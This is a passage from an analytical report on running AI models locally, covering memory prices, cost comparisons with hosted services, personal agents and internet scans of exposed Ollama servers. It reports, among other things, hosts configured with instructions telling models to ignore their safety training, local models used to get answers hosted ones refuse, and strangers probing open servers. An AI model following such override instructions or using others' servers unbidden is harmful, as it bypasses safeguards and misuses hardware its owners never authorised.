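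Demand from AI data centres is the main cause. The three companies that make nearly all advanced memory now give data centres priority over personal computers. Managed AI services therefore compete with home users for memory, and their growth makes it more expensive to build a machine that can run a good local model.

Prices are unlikely to fall much in 2027. The research company TrendForce expects them to stabilise that year and fall in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). Another research company, IDC, does not expect the shortage to ease until late 2028 (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*). Price rises had slowed by October, but industry sources expected the leading manufacturers to cut supply by 30% to 50% over the next two or three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*).

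People are also buying fewer computers. Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* reports that the three largest manufacturers shipped 11.6 million fewer PCs in the third quarter than a year earlier. IDC forecasts that shipments will fall another 11.2% in 2027 and expects the largest drop in cheap machines. Manufacturers may also put less memory in each computer to keep prices down, which would limit the size of the models people can run.

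The number of capable computers people own is probably still growing despite falling sales, but more slowly than it would have without the shortage. It shrinks only if owners discard capable machines faster than they buy them, and high prices give them a reason to keep old ones. Shipment figures cannot confirm this growth because they cover every kind of PC and leave out those already in use, so they do not show how many people own a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory or a good graphics card.

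Expensive memory mainly affects people who want to run larger models. Someone with a 16-gigabyte laptop can replace an old 8-billion-parameter model with a better one for free, but moving up to a 35-billion-parameter model may require buying a new computer while memory prices are the worst they have been in years.

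## Why users run models themselves instead of renting them

Privacy and freedom from a provider's limits are good reasons for some people to run their own model. Doing so usually doesn't save money, because a hosting company can run the same open-weight model more cheaply for almost anyone who doesn't keep a machine busy all day. Premise 4 of the argument for growth, that enough users prefer running a model themselves to renting access to one, therefore holds for a committed minority. That minority may be large enough to keep the number of machines rising, but it gives little reason to expect most AI work to move onto them.

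### Motives other than money

Researchers have described why people run models themselves, but have done much less to count how many people have each reason. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They read 134 heavily discussed posts from March 2023 to January 2025, and 2,270 comments, and sorted members' reasons into themes. Members wanted privacy, reliability, cheap experiments and models that don't refuse requests. The study doesn't report how many people gave each reason, and the forum's members are far keener on local models than most people.

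Privacy was the reason for running models locally that came up most often in a June 2026 discussion on the programmers' site Hacker News, followed by freedom from quotas, cost and offline use. This rough ranking comes from TechStackups' *Has Anyone Replaced Claude or GPT With a Local Model for Coding?*, an article drafted by Claude and edited by a person, which covers all 416 comments. Most people who had tried a local model for coding said it could not fully replace a hosted one. Qwen was by far the most common choice, but only 57 people reported running or testing it.

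#### Confidentiality

People mean different things by privacy. One member of the Reddit forum used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' words off other companies' servers. Another objected to "some American company" getting rich from personal data. Morgan, Ollama's chief executive, writes that business leaders ask him where their data goes, who can see it and how long it stays there. He has a commercial interest in this concern, but it is reasonable when coding agents send out whole files of source code.

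A contract can often protect confidentiality as well as owning the hardware can. Morgan acknowledges that some hosting companies promise not to store prompts, and that a business can run open models with a provider it trusts in a region its lawyers have approved. Only organisations that cannot accept such a promise need their own hardware. A large company that buys hardware will often manage how its employees use it, so concern about confidentiality probably leads to unmanaged compute mostly among individuals and very small firms.

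#### Usage limits and sudden changes

Users of hosted services can hit usage limits at inconvenient times. *Create Your Own Work Stack* (Bazaz, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) reports that five Claude Pro subscriptions at Grayhat, a software company with fewer than 40 people, sometimes hit their limits about halfway through the billing period. *Bring Your Own Brain?* (Price, 2025) quotes The Register's explanation that AI companies selling computing power at a loss tend to limit its use. Members of the Reddit forum also complained that unannounced changes to hosted models had broken their work.

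Limits on rented models increase demand for open models more than demand for local ones, because a user who hits one company's limit can switch to another company in minutes without buying hardware. In March 2026 Anthropic restricted the use of Claude subscriptions in open agent programs. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) offered affected users two alternatives, an open model on someone else's servers or one on their own machine, and described the hosted option as the fastest.

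#### Offline use, customisation and refusals

Offline use is the one reason to run a model locally that hosting companies cannot address, because hosted models need an internet connection. It matters on planes, in remote places and on networks that organisations keep off the internet. But most people whose computers can run a useful model are online nearly all the time.

Customisation is a more common reason. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, found that many people fine-tune models (train them further on new examples), particularly small ones, and still find it technically difficult. Hosting companies can also run a customer's modified model, so customisation explains the demand for open weights better than the demand for home hardware.

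Some users want answers that hosted models refuse to give. Members of the Reddit forum compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut", and used modified models for horror stories and erotic role-play. People with criminal aims also want such answers. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that malicious actors can adapt a local model and produce harmful material unmonitored. Lower hosted prices would not bring these users back. There may not be many of them, but they matter disproportionately to anyone worried about unmanaged compute.

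#### National control

Governments and public institutions may want AI that a foreign company cannot switch off. South Korea is paying for national models, and *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026) describes a workshop that Dutch academic institutions held on hosting their own. National control moves AI use away from American companies, but the institutions that run the models can usually manage how their staff use them.

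### Why hosted tokens are cheaper

A home machine reads the model's weights for one person, while a data centre processes many people's requests together, so each read of the weights serves all of them. A gaming card that gives one user of a 4-bit, 8-billion-parameter model at most 250 tokens per second could in principle produce a total of 10,000 per second if 40 users shared it. The card would cost the same and use only somewhat more electricity. Adding users eventually stops helping, because the arithmetic takes time and each conversation takes up memory. Mixture-of-experts models need larger groups to gain as much, since different users' tokens may be routed to different experts.

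Home machines are also idle most of the time, because their owners sleep, go to work and stop to read the answers. A hosting company can fill quiet hours with requests from customers in other time zones or with work that isn't urgent. It also spreads maintenance costs over thousands of customers.

### What a token costs at home

The cost of a million tokens on a local machine, in dollars, is:

(278 ÷ speed) × (purchase price ÷ hours worked + power × electricity price)

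Here speed is in tokens per second, power is in kilowatts and the electricity price is per kilowatt-hour. The number 278 appears because a machine producing one token per second would take 278 hours to produce a million. The hours worked are:

lifetime in years × 8,760 × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the time that the machine spends producing tokens.

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) provides realistic inputs for the table below. An RTX 5090 costs $2,000, draws 575 watts and runs Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, at 180 tokens per second. Electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table assumes the card lasts three years.

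| Use | Tokens per day | Hardware cost per million | Electricity cost per million | Total per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About two minutes a day | 20,000 | $91.32 | $0.13 | $91.45 |
| One hour a day | 648,000 | $2.82 | $0.13 | $2.95 |
| Constant | 15.6 million | $0.12 | $0.13 | $0.25 |

AI Cost Lab's *Gpt Oss 20b*, a page of hosted prices, lists a coding version of the same Qwen model at the hosting company Novita for 27 cents per million output tokens and 7 cents per million input tokens. The card that runs constantly is slightly cheaper than this, but the card that runs an hour a day costs eleven times as much per token. Someone who generates 20,000 tokens a day, or about 15,000 words, would pay Novita roughly $2 a year for the output.

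Small changes could reverse the result for the busy card. LLM Reference lists hosted output from gpt-oss-20b at 14 to 30 cents per million tokens, a twofold range for the same model. The local figure leaves out everything in the computer except the graphics card, and it uses a 2025 price from before memory became so expensive. On the other hand, a 4-bit copy would probably run faster, and hosting companies charge for long prompts that a local machine can often process quickly.

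For people who already own a suitable graphics card because they bought it for games, the only extra cost is electricity, at about 13 cents per million tokens. This is half Novita's price, although the advantage disappears if electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cost is therefore a much stronger reason to try a local model on a computer someone already has than to buy one for the purpose.

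Two members of the Reddit forum got very different results when they compared the cost of running models locally with renting them. One found that processing 8 billion tokens locally cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosting company. The other calculated that a Mac would have to run at full capacity for six years to recover its price in savings on OpenAI's models. The first member left out the price of the hardware and had a very large amount of work ready to process. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, $20 would run a 575-watt card for about 230 hours, so the card would have to process more than 9,500 tokens per second. That is only plausible if it handled many requests at once, as a data centre does.

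#### Choosing the right comparison

Pan and colleagues were much more favourable, concluding that small local models often pay for themselves within three months. They compared the cost of running an open model locally with that of using closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus. They assumed that the machine ran at full capacity throughout working hours, and they left out staff costs. On these assumptions, an RTX 5090 running Qwen3-30B pays for itself in 2.5 months compared with using GPT-5.

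But if Qwen3-30B is good enough to replace GPT-5, a business can rent Qwen3-30B instead of buying a card. At Novita's prices, the 114 million tokens that Pan and colleagues assume the card handles each month would cost about $23. Electricity for the card would cost about $15, so owning it would save $8 a month, and it would take more than twenty years to pay for itself.

Larger models are harder still to run cheaply. Pan and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b on two data-centre cards that together cost $30,000 and produce 220 tokens per second. Even if the cards ran constantly for three years, the cost by the formula above would be about $1.59 per million tokens, while Novita charges 25 cents per million output tokens. To match that price, the machine would have to produce about 1,400 tokens per second, which means serving at least six or seven people at once all day. A company with enough steady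 work might manage this, but an individual could not.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* reports costs from real work with an even larger model. One developer at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron used GLM-5.2, and briefly its predecessor, to process about 906 million tokens in 28 days. The model ran on four Nvidia data-centre chips. Renting these full-time would have cost $10,752, or $2,560 if the developer paid for only 160 hours on a shared cluster. At GLM-5.2's hosted list price, the same tokens would have cost about $1,280, even without a discount for repeated text.

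Pegatron compared its costs with those of Claude, which had come to $8,785 over the previous 28 days. Sharing a cluster looks much cheaper by that comparison, though extra work offset some of the saving. Repairs made up three-quarters of the developer's code changes with GLM, compared with 46% with Claude. The Claude agent also processed 17 times as many tokens, because it sent the accumulated conversation again with every request. Anthropic charged much less for text it had already processed, which lowered the average price to 57 cents per million tokens.

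### One company's attempt to replace hosted models

Grayhat, a small company paying about $325 a month for Claude and Codex subscriptions, tried to save money by replacing them completely with open models, including Kimi and DeepSeek. On affordable hardware, the models were either too slow or too likely to break unrelated parts of the code. The company went back to hosted agents for complex programming and bought or set aside a machine with a 16-gigabyte RTX 4080 for simpler work, such as finding documents and turning notes into tickets.

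Bazaz and colleagues estimate that this simpler work made up 30–40% of the company's AI use and that local models could handle about 90% of it, so local models displaced 27–36% of the total. They value the displaced use at $88–117 a month, compared with $10–30 a month to operate the machine. These figures are estimates from observing the team's work, not measurements. They also exclude the price of the machine and the engineers' time, and a few hours of an engineer's time each month could easily cost more than the saving.

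Moving work to a local model may not lower a company's bill, because subscriptions have a fixed price and the company saves money only if it cancels some of them. Otherwise, the main benefit is that the company takes longer to reach its subscription limits. Subscriptions can also be very cheap for heavy users. Grayhat recorded more than 25.9 billion tokens of use. Even if that use was spread over a year, it paid only about 15 cents per million tokens.

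Employees barely used the first version of the local system because each person had to connect it to the company's tools. The second version ran centrally with most settings already in place, and more people used it. The company also added software to monitor use and catch errors. The second version is therefore probably managed compute, even though it runs on the company's own hardware.

### Do falling prices make ownership pointless?

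Hosted AI keeps getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises research by Epoch AI that measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents per question.

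The average combines very different rates. The cost of a newly reached benchmark score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for new abilities before competition lowers the price. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to the cost of useful work, which includes failed attempts and human checking. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of annual falls ranging from about 3-fold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some performance levels.

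A falling hosted price makes buying hardware much riskier. Suppose a user's workload costs $100 a month to run on a hosted model today. If the price never changed, three years of renting would cost $3,600. If it fell steadily at 13-fold a year, the total would be only about $470, and a machine that cost more than that would never pay for itself, even with free electricity. At 4.7-fold a year, the break-even price for the machine would be about $770. The slower rate probably fits most local users better, because their models match scores that hosted models reached a year or more ago.

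Owners get some of the same gains, because they can download better small models for free. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) cites Mozilla's finding that inference costs for open models fell between 6-fold and 50-fold over three years. Epoch AI's figure of 13-fold a year would amount to about 2,200-fold over the same period. The figures probably differ because Mozilla tracked the price of running models, while Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching a given score, which also falls when a smaller model matches a larger one's score. If so, better models account for much of the decline, and owners benefit from them too. Owners don't benefit from cheaper new chips or from price competition between hosting companies.

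Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that falling prices make open models less of a threat to the leading AI companies than they seem. This is convincing for customers who care mainly about price and quality, but it applies much less to a therapist who cannot share patients' words or someone whose requests a hosted model refuses.

Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use more of them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power grew 2.6-fold. Most of this capacity is presumably in data centres. Falling prices therefore seem to make hardware a worse investment while greatly increasing total use, with most of the increase on hosted services. The number of local machines could still grow if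 some new users later want privacy or fewer limits.

### Will personal agents create demand for local models?

A personal agent that works around the clock could keep hardware from sitting idle. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, can manage email, files and calendars, browse the web, write code and connect to apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. If an agent kept an RTX 5090 busy 24 hours a day instead of one, the cost per million tokens would fall from $2.95 to $0.25. Agents also read private messages and documents, which gives their owners a stronger reason to keep that data on their own machines.

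However, people who run OpenClaw at home aren't necessarily running a model there. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed system for classifying agents, describes OpenClaw as "local-first" because the program runs on the user's device. The program manages the task, but the language model that decides what to do can run anywhere. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) describes how OpenClaw connects to the APIs of hosted models such as GPT and Gemini, and that kind of use is managed.

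Nobody seems to have published how many OpenClaw users run local models, but partial evidence suggests that most use relies on hosted ones. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* ranks models by the tokens they process for OpenClaw over 30 days. In one such period, the first model listed, StepFun's Step 5 Preview, processed 6.2 trillion tokens. It has 600 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. The ranking shows that hosted use is very large, but it can't show how that compares with local use, which OpenRouter's data leave out.

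Users' preferences also support this. On 3 May 2026, Kimi K2.5, GLM 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 led a community vote in Price Per Token's *Best AI Models for OpenClaw* (2026). Claude is closed, and the other two are too large for nearly all home machines. A vote measures enthusiasm more than use, but voters who mostly ran agents on laptops would probably have chosen smaller models.

Local and hosted models are becoming easier to swap. In August, Ollama (2026) announced a way to use its models inside Anthropic's Claude Desktop app. Users can choose a local model or one in Ollama's cloud, and Ollama suggests the cloud for larger coding and research tasks. An agent might use a local model to sort email and a hosted one to write a program.

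Some people run agents entirely at home. Tunguz, who invested in Ollama, has an email and coding agent that runs on a Mac with an M5 Max chip. It works through tool calls, which are requests for another program to do something, such as search an inbox. Between 20.1% and 29.4% of these calls failed, depending on which of the models he has tried was running. One model has 118 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active. Its failure rate was 7 percentage points lower than that of the 26-billion-parameter model it replaced, and it ran just as fast.

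Even a 20% failure rate is a serious problem for an agent that works unattended. If a task needs five tool calls and each has an independent 20% chance of failing, all five succeed only about a third of the time. The agent can often try again, which costs little on a machine that would otherwise be idle, but it has to notice the failure first. Until small models become more reliable, most people will probably trust a local agent only with work where mistakes are easy to spot and undo.

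## What internet scans have counted

Internet scans have found from 1,100 to 175,000 exposed hosts running Ollama, and most of the difference comes from how researchers counted. On a typical day in 2025 or 2026, strangers could probably reach around 10,000 real servers. No published series shows whether that number is rising. Censys found that exposed AI software of all kinds grew by 63% in nine months, but about half of the increase came from OpenClaw, which doesn't need to run a model locally.

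### How a scan finds a model server

A computer on the public internet has a numeric address, and each program that accepts connections uses one of 65,535 numbered ports. Ollama normally uses port 11434. A scanner tries that port at one address after another, which is practical because IPv4, the older internet addressing system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. When a machine accepts the connection, the scanner sends a web request and compares the reply with a fingerprint, a pattern that identifies a particular program. Ollama's fingerprint can be just the words "Ollama is running".

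The scanner can then request a list of the server's models, which an open Ollama server supplies without a login. It can also send a prompt to check whether a model responds. Some researchers stop before this step, probably because a prompt uses a stranger's hardware without permission. Each step gives a smaller count but better evidence that outsiders could run a model on the machine.

Many researchers search an existing index, such as Censys, Shodan or FOFA, instead of scanning the whole internet themselves. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) report in *Censys* that companies, governments and researchers use such data for purposes ranging from fixing security flaws to finding attackers' machines.

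Where a scan looks affects what it finds. Censys checks every port, and its *Ollama Drama* (2025) found more than a quarter of Ollama servers on ports other than 11434, so a scan of that port alone would have missed them. The security company Intruder instead searched public logs of web certificates for names beginning with "ai" or "llm". This method misses servers that have no domain name, and *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 210,000 of 320,102 exposed AI services had no valid domain.

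Scans can also count addresses or services more easily than they can count machines. Home internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so a long study may count one computer several times. A single address can offer thousands of services.

### How many of the servers are real

Hou and colleagues searched FOFA's index for fifteen programs that people use to run or build on AI models. As of 20 April 2025, they found 320,102 services, of which 155,423 were Ollama, 6,077 were vLLM and 4,234 were llama.cpp. Many of the others were not runtimes, including 37,242 instances of Open WebUI, a chat page that can pass prompts to Ollama or to a hosted model, and 24,531 of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool.

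They then sent requests, without logging in, to a sample of services running each program. Of 384 Ollama services, 309 responded to at least one kind of request, and 220, or 57%, responded to a request to generate text. If that share held for all the Ollama services counted, strangers could run a model on about 89,000 of them. Only 10 of the 362 vLLM services in the sample responded to any request, which fits vLLM's use in more professional set-ups.

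The figure of 89,000 is almost certainly far too high. An ordinary Ollama server uses port 11434 without encryption, but the study found only about 32,000 unencrypted services on that port. Some of the rest may have been real servers behind a web proxy, which can add encryption and use another port. Others were probably outdated records or decoys.

Hou and colleagues did not describe any method for removing decoys (honeypots) from their data. These machines imitate vulnerable software so that their operators can study attackers. Amazon hosted 88,257 of the services in the study, and one domain accounted for 6,206 services on two addresses. The researchers attribute this kind of repetition to automated hosting, but decoys seem at least as likely, since few people need thousands of copies of AI software on one machine.

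Censys tried to remove decoys from its count in September 2025. It found Ollama on 21,100 hosts in one day, more than half of them in one of Amazon's networks. Over 70% of the hosts in that network offered 49 or more services, while no host at Hetzner, a large German hosting company, offered more than 26. A machine that appears to run dozens of unrelated programs is probably a decoy, so Censys excluded every host with more than 45 services. That left about 10,600 Ollama servers, half the original number.

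The rule would miss a decoy that imitated only Ollama, and it could remove a real server that ran many programs. But the sharp difference between Amazon and Hetzner suggests that it removed far more decoys than real servers.

Censys then sent two harmless questions to every model listed on the remaining servers. About 1,500 servers, roughly 15%, answered at least one. This is much lower than the 57% in the earlier study, probably because the tests differed. Hou and colleagues checked whether the part of the server that generates text responded, while Censys checked whether a model actually answered. A decoy, or a server whose models don't fit in its memory, might pass the first test and fail the second.

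The figure of 1,500 is still likely to be too low for working servers, because a slow machine can take minutes to load a model and a scanner may give up before the machine answers. A stranger could therefore probably have got useful output from between 1,500 and 10,600 servers.

The answers gave some idea of what people used the servers for. Most were generic, such as a statement that the model was DeepSeek-R1. One server's answer quoted the Gospel of John, and the server seemed to host a religious chatbot. Answers from several others gave their purpose as helping with mental health. Some exposed hosts therefore had a specific use and were not just running a model that someone had installed and forgotten.

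### How 25,000 hosts a day became 175,000

SentinelLABS and Censys recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days, mostly in 2025. This figure is cumulative, so a host that was online for one afternoon counts as much as one that ran throughout. Of these hosts, 36% appeared only once.

The study also reports a total of 7.23 million observations, which allows an estimate of how many hosts were online at a time. If the scan recorded each active host about once a day, it found an average of about 24,700 per day, close to the 21,100 that Censys counted on one day in September before removing decoys.

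If the number of hosts online stayed at 24,700 and new hosts replaced about 515 of them each day, roughly 2%, the cumulative count would reach 175,108 in about 293 days. The count would keep rising as scanning continued, even if the number online never grew. Some of the new hosts may have been old machines with new addresses, particularly in homes.

The more useful figure is the core of about 23,000 hosts that appeared in the scan more than 100 times. They made up 13% of all hosts but accounted for nearly 76% of observations, an average of about 240 each. SentinelLABS also identified 5,000 especially capable hosts that were online 87% of the time and ran an average of 1.8 models.

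Decoys could make up a large part of that core, because their operators usually leave them running. SentinelLABS does not mention removing them. If it did not, and if half the Ollama hosts online in September were decoys, as Censys's analysis suggests, the number of real servers that stayed online for months may have been closer to 10,000 than to 23,000.

#### Whose networks the hosts are on

SentinelLABS classified the same hosts in two ways and got very different results. When it sorted them by type of network, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When it sorted them into broader tiers of infrastructure, only 32% were on telecom or residential networks, and another 32% were at the largest cloud companies. One possible reason is that telecom companies sell space in data centres as well as home connections. The 56% figure is therefore weak evidence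 that most exposed hosts are in people's homes.

Hosts at smaller hosting companies were online more consistently and were more likely to have a model running during a scan. Home and telecom hosts had more models installed but ran them less often. This would fit rented servers providing a steady service while home users try several models and turn their computers off at night. A count of hosts therefore probably exaggerates how much unmanaged computing happens in homes.

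The study left 16% to 19% of the hosts unclassified, depending on the method, and SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. The share of hosts whose owners are hard to identify is probably much higher, because identifying a server's network provider doesn't reveal which customer runs it, although the provider may know.

Hosts also cluster in a few places. Virginia, which has many large cloud data centres, had 18% of American hosts, and Beijing had 30% of Chinese ones. Virginia's share may be partly due to decoys on Amazon's servers.

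#### What the exposed hosts run

Exposed hosts run a narrow range of models. Llama was the most common family, followed by Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. This order was the same whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days online. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 hosts, or 52% of those with more than one family.

The small versions of DeepSeek-R1 are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further, so a scan that sorts models by architecture would count them under Qwen2 or Llama. This may explain why DeepSeek is missing from the top three even though the most common answer to Censys' questions gave the model's name as DeepSeek-R1.

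Most of the models are small and compressed. In the SentinelLABS study, 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantisation formats observed, compared with 19% for 16-bit, and Q4_K_M alone appeared on 48% of hosts. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts. Censys found that about three-quarters of the models running in September 2025 were smaller than 5 gigabytes, and only about 1% were larger than 50 gigabytes.

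An exposed host therefore usually runs a model small enough for an ordinary laptop or gaming card, even when the host is in a data centre. This supports the premise that people can run open-weight models on their own hardware, but the models' small size also limits how much these hosts can do.

More than 48% of hosts advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS describes them as configured to execute code and interact with other systems, but the label describes only what a model can do. The program that sent the prompt determines whether to carry out a tool call. The figure therefore shows that many hosts have models suited to agents, but not how many are connected to anything an agent could control.

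SentinelLABS found reasoning models on 26% of hosts and models that could interpret images on 22%, but the scan did not show how often anyone used them. It also found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. The scan could detect only instructions that the server revealed.

### The smaller counts of 2026

Most other searches for open Ollama servers have found about 10,000. According to The Stack, the security company Trend Micro found more than 10,000 that required no login in the first half of 2025. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gave a similar figure in February. It lists four hosting companies, Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo, as the largest networks and concludes that the servers "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks". That conclusion is too sweeping, because the four hosted only about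 a third of the total.

Two results are further from 10,000. TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online* reported that a quick Shodan search by Cisco's security researchers found just over 1,100 servers. An analysis on longform.social (2026) combined results from Shodan and Censys on 11 May and estimated 25,000 to 30,000. That estimate is close to Censys's unfiltered count from the previous September, so it may also include many decoys.

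The most recent count is the lowest among the larger scans. Rapid7's scan of 10 November 2026 found 7,675 open Ollama servers, according to Cornelißen. Germany had the most, with 1,306, followed by China with 1,130 and the United States with 1,097. Nine months earlier, LeakIX had ranked the United States first and Germany fourth. The hosting companies Hetzner and Contabo are German, so rented servers could explain much of Germany's total.

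When a stranger loads a model onto an open server, the model appears in the server's model list. Rapid7 found signs of interference by strangers in the lists of 4,209 servers (54.8%). The lists on 3,091 servers included markers with names such as "zzvitals-beacon", some of which contained the server's address. Strangers had apparently been running automated checks to find servers that would accept commands. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November, which suggests that the servers' owners rarely looked at the lists.

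Another 1,190 servers listed names such as "gpt-4o" and "claude-3-opus". OpenAI and Anthropic have never released those models' weights, so these were probably small open models under false names. An owner might rename a local model to make it work with software that requires a particular name, but a stranger could also have added the false names.

These traces make model lists less reliable as evidence of what owners run. SentinelLABS reported that the average host had three models in March and four by the end of the year, and interpreted this as a move towards using several models. If strangers were already adding models in 2025, they may account for some of the increase. The ranking of model families is probably more reliable, because the traces were unlikely to change which families were most common.

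Because 79% of these servers listed cloud models, an exposed server is weaker evidence of local inference. The servers may also run models locally. 28% had embedding models, and Rapid7 suspects that many of those servers use them to search internal documents. Cloud models hardly affect the 2025 studies, most of which used scans from before Ollama introduced them that September.

### Why the counts do not make a growth curve

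The table compares the main counts of Ollama. "Not stated" means that the published account describes no attempt to remove decoys.

| Study | When | Type of count | Decoys removed? | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Search of an index | Not stated | Services that matched a fingerprint | 155,423 |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Estimate from a sample of 384 | Not stated | Services that responded to a text request | about 89,000 |
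| Censys | September 2025 | One day | No | Reachable hosts | 21,100 |
| Censys | September 2025 | One day | Yes | Reachable servers | 10,600 |
| Censys | September 2025 | One round of prompts | Yes | Servers where a model answered | 1,500 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | Cumulative | Not stated | Hosts seen at least once | 175,108 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | Cumulative | Not stated | Hosts seen more than 100 times | about 23,000 |
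| LeakIX | February 2026 | Snapshot | Not stated | Exposed servers | about 12,000 |
| longform.social | May 2026 | Snapshot from two indexes | Not stated | Exposed servers | 25,000–30,000 |
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7 | November 2026 | One day | Not stated | Open servers with readable model lists | 7,675 |

Choosing different pairs of rows can produce almost any trend. The following four apparent changes do not measure growth, because each compares different things. Exposure seems to grow by 13% from Hou's 155,423 to SentinelLABS's 175,108, and to more than double from Censys's filtered count to the estimate of May 2026. It seems to fall by 28% from the same filtered count to Rapid7's count, and by 96% from SentinelLABS's total to Rapid7's.

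The two most comparable figures are perhaps Censys's unfiltered count of 21,100 and the estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 eight months later, which would imply growth of 18% to 42%. But the later estimate also drew on Shodan, which may have found servers that Censys missed. The number of decoys may also have grown, since attackers had become more interested in open models.

Measuring growth would require the same scanner to search the same ports at regular intervals, with the same fingerprint and decoy filter. SentinelLABS scanned for 293 days, so it probably had the data to plot a growth curve, but its report gives no monthly totals. Although the report refers to a growing population of hosts, a cumulative count can rise even when the number of hosts online does not.

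Even a perfect series of scans would count exposed servers, not the people running models. If Ollama's users doubled but owners got better at securing their servers, the number of exposed hosts might still fall. Ollama's reported 10 million monthly users outnumbered the open servers that Rapid7 found in November 2026 by about 1,300 to one.

### The rise in all exposed AI software

*The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a comparison that avoids some of these problems because Censys made both counts. Censys found AI-related software at 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and at 267,915 in July 2026, an increase of 63% in nine months. The number of exposed industrial control systems rose by only about 4% in two and a half years, so general growth of the internet does not fully explain the rise in AI software.

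The count covers 44 products, and most of the addresses in it are not evidence that anyone is running a model locally. It includes model servers, but also gateways, databases and tools that connect AI to other software (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*). Some of these tools exist mainly to use hosted models.

#### n8n

The most common product in July was n8n, found at 113,926 addresses, or 43% of the total. People use it to build automated workflows, such as one that copies a customer's email into a database and sends an alert to Slack. A workflow can include a step that sends text to an AI model, but the model may run on the same machine or elsewhere.

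According to Hinton, n8n began as an ordinary automation platform and later started promoting itself for AI. Some of the 113,926 n8n servers probably don't use a language model, so the figure measures the spread of automation software as much as the spread of AI.

#### OpenClaw

OpenClaw has a control panel that its owner can open in a web browser, and scans count the panels that anyone on the internet can reach. The first version with a panel came out on 5 January 2026. Pogorelec reports that Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April. Sabin (2026) reports in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that the final Censys report put the number at more than 54,000.

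OpenClaw could therefore account for about 54,000 of the 104,000 addresses added between October and July. Without it, the increase in exposed AI software would have been about 30% instead of 63%. The 30% figure would be somewhat higher if many of the machines running OpenClaw also ran another product on the list.

An exposed panel shows that an agent is running on the machine, but most of these agents probably use a hosted model. Many of the machines are also cloud servers rather than home computers. A separate analysis on longform.social (2026) found 63,070 live OpenClaw installations on 31 March, about half of them on servers belonging to the Chinese cloud companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

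The number of exposed OpenClaw panels grew from 2 to 85,478 in three months and then fell by more than a third. Some owners may have stopped using OpenClaw, while others may have kept it and closed the panel to outsiders, but researchers cannot distinguish the two from a scan.

#### What remains

Excluding n8n and OpenClaw, about 100,000 addresses remain across 42 other products, including Ollama and LiteLLM. LiteLLM gives a company's programs a single connection to many AI providers. Censys (2026) reported in a preview of its findings that exposed LiteLLM servers nearly doubled in nine months. LiteLLM can also connect to local models, but Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes it as a hub for commercial ones, so much of LiteLLM's growth may reflect greater use of managed services.

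Langflow, a tool for building agents, grew even faster, by 169%. Like n8n, it can use either local or hosted models. The growth of these products shows that many more people are building software around AI and leaving it open to the internet. But the number of people running open-weight models on their own hardware could have grown by much less than 63%, or even fallen.

The company Mysterium VPN reported a smaller count of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required a standard web login (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). This figure from September 2026 cannot be compared with Rapid7's count of 7,675 Ollama servers two months later, because "AI endpoints" is a broader category.

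Censys also revised its totals. The preview gave about 183,000 addresses in October 2025 and more than 294,000 nine months later, across 43 products. The final report covered one more product but gave totals about 10% lower for both dates. Censys may have removed decoys or false matches. In a note on the preview, Censys says it did something similar for industrial systems in August, but doesn't mention AI software.

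The revision barely changed the growth rate, which was 61% in the preview and 63% in the final report. Censys's growth estimate is therefore probably more reliable than its totals. Its two July totals differ by about 26,000 addresses, more than twice the number of Ollama servers Censys considered genuine in September 2025.

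## How much inference runs outside managed services?

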